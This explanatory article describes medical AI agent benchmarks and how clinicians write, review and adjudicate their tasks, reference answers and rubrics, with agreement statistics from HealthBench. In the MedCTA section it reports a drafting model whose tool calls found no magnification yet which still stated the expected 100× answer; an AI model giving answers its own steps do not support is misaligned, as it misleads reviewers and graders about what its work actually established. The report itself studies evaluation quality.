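# Medical test sets for AI agents and the clinicians who verify them

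## Medical agents and the tests they are given

A medical AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that carries out a clinical task in several steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a search engine or a hospital's record system, and the result affects the next step. Developers compare agents using test sets, or benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In medicine, clinicians write or check much of this material because errors in the answer key are hard for anyone else to spot.

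The word "agent" has no settled meaning in the medical literature. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of systems in which a language model drives the planning and can use tools, keep a memory or take actions. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, included systems regardless of label if they pursued a goal over several steps and had at least one mechanism such as planning, tool use, memory or revision after feedback. A chatbot that answers a medical question in one go meets neither definition. Fan and colleagues found 557 studies that met theirs. Most of the evidence in those studies came from public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small panels of experts, so what is known about medical agents depends largely on the test sets.

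### One task, step by step

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of one agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. The agent worked in a copy of an electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds a patient's notes, results, prescriptions and orders. The copy ran on a test server and held data from a real patient, whose details the researchers had altered.

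The patient is a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol, a hormone she replaces with tablets. She has written to her clinic about fatigue, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and poor appetite. The agent's task is to act as her hormone specialist, review her history, judge whether her dose is adequate, and save a management plan with any tests and referrals she needs.

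The agent started with six searches, which returned her personal details, diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results, vital signs and social history. It then ran narrower searches for single values such as cortisol and sodium. From a high level of renin, a substance that helps to regulate blood pressure, it wrongly concluded that her adrenal glands themselves had failed. Her condition was secondary, meaning that the problem was in the signals from her pituitary gland, after long use of steroid eye drops and opioids. Her adrenal glands still made the salt-retaining hormone aldosterone. The eye drops were in the medication list that the agent had retrieved. Its plan recommended fludrocortisone, a substitute for aldosterone. She did not need the drug, and it can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and overload the body with fluid. The plan also named an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent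 never created the separate order that a referral requires in a record system.

The full record of such a run, including the reasoning, tool calls, their results and the final answer, is its *trajectory*. A grader can assess only the end product or split the task into milestones, called *checkpoints*, and grade each one. PhysicianBench has checkpoints for retrieving data, reasoning about it, acting in the record and writing the note, and Liu and colleagues chose this run because it went wrong in all four. The main result usually reported is *pass@1*, the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt. PhysicianBench counts a task only if the agent completes all of it, so if a checkpoint covers the referral, this run would have failed even with a correct diagnosis.

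Other agents do not work with patient records. In *deep search*, an agent answers a question that takes many rounds of searching and reading because no single page holds the answer. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes out its reasoning, then runs a search, opens a page or gives its answer. Each search result or page is added to the history on which the next step depends, and the loop ends when the evidence satisfies every condition in the question. The paper's agent, built at the Chinese company Alibaba, is *domain-specialised*, meaning that it has had further training, or has special tools, for one field. The team started with a general research agent and trained it on Chinese medical questions mixed with general ones.

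### From exam questions to tasks in a record

Early tests of medical language models used questions from doctors' exams. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a test set of real and mock licensing questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, 12,723 of them in English. One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He had unprotected sex on a recent trip, his urine contains white blood cells, and his urine culture is negative. The model picks the most likely cause from chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. Chlamydia is the *reference answer*, the one scored as correct.

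The best method of 2020 got 36.7% of the English *MedQA* questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. By April 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *MedQA* page was 96.52%, and the firm had stopped running the test on new models.

Jin and colleagues needed little clinical help with their answers because the exam material came with a key. Instead, two doctors took samples of 100 questions and checked whether the textbooks supplied to the models held enough evidence to answer them. The textbooks did for 88% of the sampled American questions.

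An exam question gives the model all the relevant facts and asks it to choose an answer. Real consultations rarely work that way, and the next tests moved towards conversation. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations in which the model writes a free-text reply. Physicians could not mark these replies with a multiple-choice answer key, so they wrote *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria, often with points attached. AgentClinic instead requires the model to question a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues, summarising that work, note that accuracy could fall to a tenth of its level on static questions. The model does not open a patient's record or place an order in either test.

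*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on clinical tasks in a simulated medical record system. Its results are dated, since the models it tested are from 2024 and early 2025, but its design shows what a test of agents needs. Two internal medicine physicians at Stanford wrote 300 tasks in ten categories, all common jobs that a computer might take over. The team filled the record system with the profiles of 100 patients and about 785,000 entries, and gave the agent functions for searching it and adding to it. Half of the tasks only require looking something up, such as a patient's latest magnesium level, while the other half require changing the record.

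In one of these tasks, the agent has to check the patient's most recent potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order a supplement. The task includes the hospital's code for the drug and the dosing rule, which is 10 units of oral potassium for every 0.1 below the threshold. With a threshold of 3.5, a reading of 3.2 calls for 30 units. This leaves very little medical judgement to the agent, which makes the result easy for a program to mark.

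The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks, including 85.33% of the look-ups and 54% of the tasks that change the record. Its success rate varied more with task length, from 100% on one-step tasks to 23.33% on those with three or more steps. Some of the failures had little to do with medicine. Models commonly replied in a sentence where the grader expected a bare number, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an invalid command in 54% of cases. The overall score does not distinguish poor clinical work from poor formatting.

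Jiang and colleagues scored only single attempts. Tests in other fields often use pass@k, which gives credit if any of *k* attempts succeeds. That suits programmers, who can throw away bad drafts, but they argue that it suits a hospital ward less well, where a single wrong order can have serious consequences.

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), Kameron Black, one of the two physicians behind the tasks, described "a surprising amount of improvement" among newer models. He thought agents might be ready for basic clinical "housekeeping" sooner than people had expected. Later tests are longer and closer to clinical practice. PhysicianBench, for example, takes its cases from real requests for specialist advice and needs an average of 27 tool calls per task, whereas MedAgentBench stopped every run after eight rounds.

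### Why an agent is harder to test

A multiple-choice question has a fixed input, one response and one answer key. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) point out that clinical work often allows several safe routes to the same end. When a patient arrives in the emergency department with abdominal pain, the doctor's questions inform the choice of blood tests, the blood tests guide the choice of scan, and both bear on the treatment. Two good doctors may do this differently. A third may reach the correct diagnosis after needless or badly ordered investigations, and a grader who sees only the diagnosis will give all three the same mark. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want tests to assess the whole trajectory: whether each action made sense when the agent took it, whether the agent skipped a safety check, and whether it wasted resources. They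 also want test writers to define a range of acceptable practice rather than one fixed path. This takes much more work than writing an answer key, and they concede that it will be expensive.

Sometimes the end point varies as well. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning*, describe a 63-year-old man with lung cancer that has spread to a lymph node in the chest but that surgeons could probably remove. Some specialists would give drugs and then operate, while others would combine chemotherapy with radiotherapy, without surgery. Both positions are defensible, but a test set that uses one as its reference answer marks the other as an error. Zhou and colleagues consider one reference answer enough for recalling a fact, recognising what a guideline recommends or working out the stage of a cancer. They object to using agreement with a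 single answer as the only measure where the evidence is thin or the choice depends on what the patient wants.

An agent's orders change the patient record, so the system must be reset before another run can start from the same patient. In MedAgentBench, the simulated system took about 90 seconds to start, and Jiang and colleagues avoided resets by never carrying out the orders. Their software checked that each order was readable, returned a success message to the agent, and kept the contents for grading afterwards. This approach is repeatable and takes few resources, but the system never refuses an order for a clinical reason, and the agent never finds its own earlier orders when it looks at the record again. In PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues used more resources to run every task in a fresh copy of the record system. Orders change the record there, and part of the grading consists of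 querying it for what the agent created.

Deep search has the opposite problem because nobody can reset the web. Pages change, search engines reorder their results, and the same agent may find different evidence a month later. A test writer could restrict the agent to a fixed collection of documents, but Lin and colleagues count reliance on such offline sources among the weaknesses of earlier medical search agents, because these sources do not resemble the real web. An agent may also answer correctly without searching, since leading models learned enough medicine in training to answer many questions from memory. Such an answer does not show whether the agent can find information.

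### Why clinicians come in

A programmer who writes a software test can usually tell whether the output is right. Similarly, anyone who can subtract can check the dose in the potassium task. The adrenal case is harder to check because its plan is based on a real laboratory value and names a real disease and the drug doctors use for it. A reader without medical training has no reason to doubt the plan. Recognizing the danger requires knowing how the two forms of the illness differ and what the eye drops imply.

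The same ignorance can lead to a wrong reference answer. If the task writer had recorded the wrong form of the disease, this agent would have gained credit for its diagnosis, a better agent would have lost it, and the scores would have looked normal. MedQA could use the exam's own answer key, but no examiner has settled the answer to a task taken from a clinic or a question assembled from web pages. Language models now help draft such material too, as they did for PhysicianBench, and they can make the same plausible mistakes in writing a reference answer as in answering a question. The people who build these tests therefore ask clinicians to read the task, the reference answer and the grading rule before testing any agent.

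An answer approved by a clinician can still be uncertain. Zhou and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which 12 expert boards each recommended treatment for the same 50 simulated cancer cases, based on the tumour's genetic profile. On average, the boards matched the agreed expert recommendation 62% of the time, and less often where the evidence was weak. Anyone relying on an expert-verified test therefore needs to know what the clinicians checked, how reliable that checking is and what it costs before judging what a high score shows about whether an agent is safe to use on patients.

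## What clinicians check, and how

Developers may call a test set "expert-verified" even if clinicians did only one of five jobs. The clinicians may have written test items, reviewed items that someone else drafted, settled disputes between reviewers, written the rubric, or checked that the automatic grader marks answers as a doctor would.

Two Stanford physicians wrote the MedAgentBench tasks themselves, so they had to decide on the right action before there was any text to agree with. A reviewer receives a question with an answer attached and looks for faults. Reviewing is faster, so one doctor can get through many more items, but omissions are hard to see in a finished text. If a reference answer for the adrenal patient had left out the steroid eye drops, every sentence in it could still have been true. A reviewer would have had to find the drops in her medication list and realise that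 they mattered.

Settling disagreements between reviewers is called *adjudication*. Reviewers can vote, defer to a senior doctor, discuss the item until everyone agrees, or drop it. Dropping the item is easiest, but it leaves the test with items that doctors agree on and fewer of the cases that Zhou and colleagues worry about, where more than one treatment is defensible.

Rubric writers decide what a good answer must contain without writing the answer. In HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test set of 2,500 cases, has exactly 30 criteria per case. This keeps the cases uniform, but a simple case may not contain 30 things worth grading.

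Clinicians can check the automatic grader only after the rubrics are finished and there are answers to mark. The check is needed even when the rubrics are good, because a grader that misapplies them still produces bad scores. For *MedCTA*, a test of agents that work on medical images, Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had a clinician score 144 agent runs by hand and compared those scores with the grader's. OpenAI made a similar comparison for HealthBench, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The ClinConsensus team went further and paired its main grader, a general model, with a smaller one that physicians supervised.

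### A search question with only one answer

Lin and colleagues took some of the 140 questions in the QuarkMedSearch test from existing test sets, including BrowseComp, a collection of web-search puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. They generated the others with their own question-writing software, which also produced the agent's training material. To keep the test separate from the training, they made sure that no key entity in a test question, such as a disease or a drug, was also a core entity in the training data.

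The software begins with a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the links between them. It favours terms with few links, because models have already memorised the common diseases, and follows a chain of four to six steps. The last term becomes the answer, and a language model turns the chain into a question. An agent then lengthens the chain with facts from the web until a strong model can no longer answer from memory. Next, the software obscures the details by replacing dates with ranges of years, people with their occupations, and medical terms with descriptions of symptoms. Finally, several agents try the question, which is kept only if every attempt produces the expected answer.

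Replacing a name with a description can leave a question with more than one correct answer. Suppose a question asks, "Which chromosome carries the gene behind Wilson's disease?" One search will find the answer, chromosome 13. To make the question harder, the software might replace the name and ask, "Which chromosome carries the gene behind an inherited disease in which a metal builds up in the liver?" That description fits Wilson's disease, in which the metal is copper. It also fits haemochromatosis, in which the metal is iron, and the gene behind the most common form of that disease is on chromosome 6. An agent that answers "6" would be marked wrong even though its answer is correct for the question as written.

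A reviewer who notices this can add that the disease often leaves a brown ring at the edge of the cornea. Haemochromatosis does not cause this ring, so the answer is 13 again. But the ring is a well-known sign, and searching for it quickly turns up Wilson's disease, so the fix makes the hidden disease easier to find.

Lin and colleagues' software checks that a question has a single answer by looking for agreement among agents, but this is weak evidence. If every agent thinks of Wilson's disease first, they all answer 13 and the question passes, even if another answer also fits. The team therefore invited medical experts to review each candidate question. The experts checked that the wording was clear and allowed only one answer, and that neither a medical expert nor a leading model could answer from memory. They also verified every condition in the question, along with the person, disease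 or institution behind it, to confirm that the chain led to one correct answer.

Requiring questions to be difficult makes it harder to check that each has only one answer. A doctor who cannot answer a question from memory probably cannot rule out other answers from memory either, so the reviewer has to repeat the search and also look for answers that nobody has proposed. Even if the reviewer finds no other answer on the open web, one may still exist.

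The paper includes one real question in full, translated from Chinese. The question is which "honorary project" a particular hospital obtained in 2025. The clues lead from a light treatment for lymphoma of the skin to a DNA-repair enzyme, then to Fanconi anaemia, an inherited blood disorder, then to a 2025 study of the disorder, and finally to the hospital of the study's corresponding author, in southwest China.

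After 29 tool calls, Lin and colleagues' agent had two candidate answers. The hospital had won a place in a "flagship" programme that combines Chinese and Western medicine, and a record 51 national research grants. The agent chose the flagship programme because it sounded more like a title. That was the intended answer, and Lin and colleagues present the choice as a success. It is probably the better reading. But the question had passed an expert check for a single answer, even though its last step depends on what counts as an honour, which a medical degree does little to help decide.

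To balance the set, Lin and colleagues sorted the questions into six categories, including drugs, diseases and medical institutions. They cut questions from the crowded categories and added machine-generated questions to the sparse ones. They do not report how many experts took part, what their specialties were or how many read each question, so a reader cannot tell whether a panel or a single doctor approved a question.

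### A specialist's reply turned into a task

PhysicianBench builds its tasks from past electronic consultations, or e-consults, in which a primary care doctor sends a question through the record system to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and writes back with advice. Liu and colleagues began with 185 candidate cases from Stanford's archive. They kept only those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and more than one kind of data from the record, and finished with 100 tasks.

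A language model helped draft the instruction to the agent, a summary of the solution, the grading scripts for the checkpoints and a checklist for the reviewers for each task. The finished set has 670 checkpoints, between six and seven per task.

Eleven clinicians then reviewed the drafts in a web application. The reviewer saw the instruction, the solution and a summary of the patient, and could open the full record as a spreadsheet. The checklist covered five matters:

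- whether the instruction had only one reading;
- whether the medical reasoning was sound;
- whether the solution left out anything that a competent clinician would do, such as checking for a reason not to give a drug;
- whether any step could harm the patient;
- whether the values and dates matched the record.

For each item the reviewer chose a category, such as "clear" or "ambiguous", and had to justify any unfavourable choice in writing. Liu and colleagues also list the checkpoints among the things under review.

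An AI agent edited the tasks based on the clinicians' comments and made any related changes needed in other files. If a reviewer wanted a lower dose in the solution, for example, the script that checks the patient's record for the order would also have to change, or the grader would fail an agent that got the dose right. Physicians then saw a before-and-after comparison of every edit, next to the comment that prompted it, and approved or rejected it. Rejected edits went back to the agent until the physicians had approved everything.

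Eight of the eleven reviewers worked in internal medicine. The others were a cardiologist, an emergency physician and a psychiatrist. The tasks cover 21 fields, including gynaecology, dermatology and ear, nose and throat medicine, so in many cases the reviewer was not a specialist in the subject. Liu and colleagues answer that a board-certified specialist had already given the clinical advice. They describe the reviewers as "second-tier", with the job of checking that the task reflected that advice faithfully and introduced nothing unsafe. A general physician can check a gynaecologist's reply in this way without being able to write one.

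That is reasonable as long as the task stays close to the reply, but Liu and colleagues moved the task away from it in two ways. To protect patients' privacy, they shifted laboratory values, removed some diagnoses and medicines, added irrelevant ones, and had language models rewrite the notes. They also recast cases for other roles and settings so that the agent would not always be answering a consultation request.

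In the adrenal case, for example, the reference answer depends partly on the steroid eye drops. If the changes had happened to remove the drops from the patient's medication list, the specialist's advice would have been right for the real woman but unsupported by the altered record. Comparing the solution with that record should catch a missing drug. Judging whether a shifted laboratory value now calls for a different treatment is harder, and a reviewer from the same specialty would have an advantage. The items on omissions and safety also require medical judgement, not just a comparison of the task with the reply.

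The reply is also limited because it is one specialist's opinion. Its strength is that the specialist wrote it for a real patient whose doctor was going to act on it, with no test in mind.

### A machine's route, corrected

Ashraf and colleagues designed MedCTA to grade the agent's steps as well as its answer, so each of the 107 tasks has a reference trajectory that leads to the answer. The agent has five tools, which read the text in an image, describe the whole image, describe one region of it, search Google and do arithmetic.

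The team started with existing questions about medical images, most of which a model could answer in a single step. A language model that can process images rewrote them as tasks for several tools, but it tended to reveal the steps. For example, it turned "What type of thrombosis is shown in the image?" into an instruction to locate two named veins, check each for a clot and then decide on the type. Human annotators cut this back to a plain question about the type of clot in the scan, so that the agent would have to work out the steps itself. Clinicians then checked that the question made medical sense and that an agent could answer it with the tools.

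The trajectories went through a similar process, in which a model drafted each one and technical annotators ran it and removed steps that were redundant or likely to fail. Clinicians then checked that the image was good enough to interpret, the question was realistic, the steps resembled how a doctor would work, and the evidence supported the answer. They could correct a task or remove it from the set.

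One draft concerned a microscope image of gut tissue in three panels, labelled "Naive", "Th1" and "Th2" after three states of the T cell, a type of immune cell. The source dataset had a question about the magnification of the image, with the answer 100×. The drafting model turned this into a task to find the magnification printed on the figure and report it exactly. Its trajectory ran as follows:

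1. The tool that describes images found no clear magnification.
2. The tool that reads text returned only the three panel labels.
3. A check of the upper part of the image found no magnification, and neither did a check of the lower part.
4. The draft then gave the answer as 100×.

None of the steps in the draft supports its answer. Ashraf and colleagues had instructed the model to end with the dataset's answer, character for character, so it could search properly, find nothing and still give the expected figure. Anyone who checked only the answer would have seen that it matched the dataset.

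The reviewers abandoned the magnification question and used another from the dataset, about the type of cells in the image. The clinicians shortened this answer too, because it placed the tissue in the proximal colon, the first part of the large bowel, which nobody could tell from the picture. In the final trajectory, one tool reads the three labels, another identifies the lining of the gut, and a third reports differences in the cells between the panels. The answer is naive T cells, Th1 cells and Th2 cells. Every part of the answer now has support, though nearly all of that support comes from the single tool call that reads the labels. As with the ring in the eye, the changes that made the answer well supported also made the task easier.

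Ashraf and colleagues blinded their clinicians to the predictions of the models under test, which prevents reviewers from adjusting the reference answer, even unintentionally, towards what a favoured model said. The clinicians still saw the draft, which also came from a model. The team names OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of the models it used for drafting, and it later tested other OpenAI models against the finished trajectories. If models from one company tend to solve a problem in similar steps, the tested OpenAI models could have a small advantage that blinding does not remove.

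### Rubrics instead of answers

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's second health test set, consists of conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, the company's product for doctors. They used it for advice on a patient's care, for writing and documentation, and for medical research. The examples have no reference trajectory and no single right answer. The team selected 525 examples from 15,079 candidates for their quality, their difficulty, and how well they represented doctors' work. Examples that were hard for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the test set as in the original pool.

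Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, divide the 525 requests into 236 about care, 147 about research and 142 about writing. In 191 of the 525, the physician was trying to make the model fail, and 115 include a follow-up question that makes sense only given what came before.

At least three physicians wrote each rubric and adjudicated it repeatedly over three phases. Each rubric has criteria that add points and criteria that subtract them. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

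Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe a request where the weights matter. A doctor wants a translation of patient instructions that recommend loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a temperature of 38.5 °C. Loperamide slows the gut, and doctors avoid it when diarrhoea comes with a fever, because an infection may be the cause. A hypothetical rubric might give 4 points for an accurate translation and 6 for a warning about the loperamide, and deduct 3 for adding a drug that the original does not mention. An accurate translation without the warning would score 4 out of 10.

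Physicians could reasonably disagree about those numbers. One might say that a translator should not change a colleague's instructions and should send the warning to the doctor in a separate note, while another might consider a translation without the warning worthless, however accurate. No laboratory value or guideline determines how many points the warning deserves. If one physician had written the rubric alone, the score would reflect that physician's view, and nobody would know that others disagreed. This is the main reason to have several people work on each rubric.

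A model can score badly because the question is hard or because the rubric is faulty, so selecting questions with low scores tends to collect faulty rubrics as well as difficult questions. Adjudication can remove these rubrics if it happens after the selection. The selection also makes the set unlike the questions doctors ask on an ordinary day, which Hicks and colleagues accept so that future models have room to improve.

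OpenAI built the test and sells some of the models the test ranks. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that OpenAI has published only overall scores, not individual answers, so outsiders cannot check that it treated every system alike. They also have a stake, because their employer makes a medical agent that they compare with OpenAI's. The choice of difficult examples should not have helped OpenAI, because its team looked for questions that its own models answered poorly.

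### Who the reviewers were and what they could see

| Test set | What the clinicians started from | Who they were | How the review ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuarkMedSearch | Questions from older test sets and from software | Medical experts, number and specialties not given | Approval of each question |
| PhysicianBench | A machine draft based on a specialist's reply | 11 clinicians, 8 of them in internal medicine | Repeated edits until physicians approved every change |
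| MedCTA | A machine-drafted question and trajectory | Clinicians, number and specialties not given | Correction through adjudication, or removal |
| HealthBench Professional | Conversations that physicians had written | At least three physicians per rubric | Adjudication over three phases |

Reviewers can be independent of the people who built the test, of each other, or of the company whose model is being tested. PhysicianBench does well on independence from the company, because Liu and colleagues had no model of their own in the comparison. The same is true of Ashraf and colleagues, who work at a Saudi university and at MIT. Alibaba and OpenAI each built a test and evaluated their own system on it. The PhysicianBench reviewers were a separate group from the specialists who had answered the original consultations, but they too came through Stanford's networks, and doctors at one hospital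 tend to share habits.

Independent review is rarer. For a subset of MedCTA chosen to cover different kinds of image and lengths of trajectory, Ashraf and colleagues had several clinicians judge each item separately and recorded their verdicts before any discussion. In HealthBench Professional, physicians adjudicate rubrics in rounds, where they see and respond to each other's views. That probably produces better rubrics, but a rubric approved by three physicians this way does not reflect three independent opinions.

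Of the three test sets that involved machine-written drafts, only MedCTA describes blinding. PhysicianBench reviewers needed blinding less in their first review if they read the drafts before any agent had attempted the tasks. In HealthBench Professional, the physicians who wrote the conversations knew they were talking to an OpenAI model.

Matching reviewers to items by specialty matters most when an item requires a new clinical judgement. The images in MedCTA include body scans, tissue slides and photographs of the retina, and few doctors read all three professionally. Hicks and colleagues matched specialists to questions when they collected doctors' answers to compare with the models'. Liu and colleagues relied on the original consultation instead, with the limits already described.

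People outside a project can review the protocol afterwards. *InclusionMed* (2026) used software to go through 388 candidate medical test sets, record how each team had built and annotated its items, and flag possible errors for humans to check. An audit on this scale mostly examines procedure and documentation, so it should not count as a second clinical reading of every item. Only 104 of the 388 came with enough material for someone else to rerun the test directly. The paper's ranking of models used five test sets, including HealthBench Professional and PhysicianBench.

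### Accepting a draft's mistakes

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a person's judgement to stay close to the first answer they see. *Automation bias* is the related tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. Researchers studied both long before language models, and both can occur when a protocol gives a clinician a machine's draft.

Suppose the draft solution in the adrenal case had contained the agent's wrong diagnosis, with the high renin level as evidence. A doctor who started from the draft could look up the renin level, confirm that it was high, and move on to the next item on the checklist without noticing that the diagnosis was wrong. A doctor who instead started from the record and asked what was wrong with the woman would have a good chance of noticing the eye drops.

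There is little direct evidence on how often this happens when clinicians verify test sets. The closest result concerns the original HealthBench, where doctors edited answers from OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that their edits improved the answers of the 2024 models, but that by April 2025 the newer models did better on their own. The doctors in the earlier round clearly did more than approve the drafts. The later result suggests that reviewers have less to add as drafts get better, which is worrying if the remaining mistakes are also the hardest to see. But the scores measure the quality of a whole answer. A doctor could raise a score by adding missing advice and still leave a wrong dose in place, so the result is weak evidence of how many errors the doctors caught.

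MedCTA's second worked example is less reassuring than the one about gut tissue. The image is a bar chart from a study of sentinel nodes, the lymph nodes that a spreading cancer usually reaches first. The task is to name the methods the researchers used to find cancer in them. The chart shows only the names of a stain and several biological markers, and clinicians pointed out that nobody could identify the laboratory methods from those labels without outside knowledge. The team added a Google search to the trajectory to supply that knowledge.

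The final answer nevertheless includes "Southern blot", a technique for detecting particular pieces of DNA. The term appears in neither the trajectory's tool results nor the draft answer. It came from the source dataset, whose wording the drafting model was instructed to preserve, and under their guidelines, technical annotators could not alter the intended outcome. The clinicians approved the item after its route was changed.

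The original study may well have used Southern blotting, so the answer could be true. But the clinicians' tasks included confirming that the evidence in the trajectory supported the answer, and it did not support this part. The anchor in this case was an inherited answer that predated the machine's draft. Ashraf and colleagues chose the two examples to illustrate their method, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The examples do show that the same procedure can remove one unsupported claim and keep another.

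Liu and colleagues report that PhysicianBench tasks needed at least two rounds of review on average. The procedure already consists of an initial review and an approval review, so two rounds may be close to the minimum rather than a sign of critical reading. It would be more useful to know how many changes the reviewers asked for and how many of the agent's edits they rejected.

Some details of that procedure could encourage reviewers to accept items. A reviewer who is satisfied with an item only has to select a category, while one who objects has to write an explanation. This gives reviewers a small but steady reason to accept items over a session of about 20 minutes. The before-and-after display makes changes easy to judge, but it also draws attention to the changed text. If the first reviewer misses a mistake in the original draft, the approval stage may miss it too, because it won't appear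 as a change. However, the reviewers could check the draft against a specialist's advice. That should help them catch a draft that contradicts the advice, though not one that repeats an error in it.

Developers could measure the effect with little extra work. They could plant known mistakes in a sample of drafts, such as a wrong dose, a missing safety check or an extra diagnosis, and count how many the reviewing clinicians find. A second group could write solutions to the same cases from the record alone. If the reviewers let through errors that the writers did not make, the difference would be an estimate of how many errors got through because the reviewers started from a draft.

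## When clinicians disagree

Two clinicians can reach different verdicts on the same test item even when neither has overlooked anything. If this happens often, a model may lose points for answers that many doctors would accept. The developers must also decide how to handle disputed items, and their decision can change the scores.

### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it is high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Two doctors who each approved 90 of 100 items at random would still agree on about 82.

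*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their overall approval rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below that level.

HealthBench provides a large worked example. OpenAI had physicians judge whether models' replies met certain criteria, with "met" and "not met" as the only options. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that 77% of these judgements were "met" and that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. If all the judgements had come from two physicians with the same approval rate, 100 cases would divide like this:

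| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 65.75 | 11.25 | 77 |
| First physician: not met | 11.25 | 11.75 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The two physicians agree on 65.75 + 11.75 = 77.5 of 100 cases. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 65 (0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646). Kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36, which is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The physicians agree much more often on good replies than on bad ones. When one says "met", the other agrees 85% of the time, compared with only 51% when one says "not met".

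Kappa can also mislead when reviewers approve nearly everything. For *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians checked labels that a language model had given to 80 health queries. Both clinicians found the label reasonable for 92–95% of the queries, depending on the type of label, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Two reviewers who each approve 97% of items would agree on 94% by chance, so a few split verdicts can reduce kappa to zero. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* attributes the low values to this effect and treats the consensus as real. That is probably right, but two reviewers who approved almost every label out of habit would have produced similar figures.

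Some researchers therefore publish several coefficients. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five models had answered clinical questions correctly. Raw agreement averaged 84.1% and kappa averaged 0.61. An adjusted version of kappa, which assumes chance agreement of one half regardless of how common each verdict is, averaged 0.68. The same adjustment would raise HealthBench's figure from 0.36 to 0.55. Test sets can be compared fairly only if they use the same coefficient, and it helps to know how common each verdict was.

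Kappa in this form suits verdicts that fall into categories. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being scored rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ICC can describe a single rater or the average of a panel, and the panel's figure is higher whenever raters agree at all.

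*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports the reliability of five experts' combined ratings, which ranges from 0.75 for instructions on taking the medicine to 0.94 for the Western diagnosis. A standard formula converts the lower value to about 0.37 for a single expert (0.748 / (5 − 4 × 0.748)). If a test set relied on one such expert to judge those instructions, the scores would be much less reliable than the published 0.75 suggests.

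The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. The same five experts reached 0.90 when they scored prescriptions from AI models but only 0.67 for those from doctors, possibly because the models' prescriptions varied more in quality, which made them easier to tell apart.

### What the HealthBench physicians disagreed about

HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench. A language model generated most of the conversations from material physicians listed. Besides the criteria written for single conversations, HealthBench has 34 "consensus criteria" that recur across 3,671 conversations. Several physicians validated these criteria, which cover important behaviours such as telling someone to seek emergency care.

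The physicians also used the consensus criteria to grade models' replies, so that OpenAI could compare their grades with those of its automatic grader. OpenAI's team suggested many reasons why the physicians disagreed, including ambiguous criteria, different specialties and different attitudes to risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each mattered, using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases.

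Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts. Some physicians were stricter than others, but a typical physician's approval rate was only about 7 percentage points from the average. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet. The remaining 81.8% came from neither the physicians' overall strictness nor the criteria's overall difficulty.

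Strict or eccentric graders are therefore not the main cause of disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the worst criteria would not help much either. In a separate analysis of which cases physicians disagreed about, the criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation.

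The 81.8% includes ordinary differences between replies as well as disagreement over individual cases, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. They treat all of it as disagreement, which overstates the amount. For example, one reply may tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance while another does not, and physicians can agree about both. As a rough estimate from the kappa calculation, about 36% of the variation is common to two physicians judging the same case. The criterion accounts for 16 points of that, which leaves about 20 points for differences between replies that both physicians noticed. On this estimate, roughly 60 of the 82 points are disagreement, which is still far more than the physicians' strictness can explain.

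Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that could identify a disputed case in advance, and most of them were of little use:

- Disagreement was 20.8% in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine, and no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably.
- Physicians who seemed to be judging cases in their own specialty agreed no more often, although the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they received.
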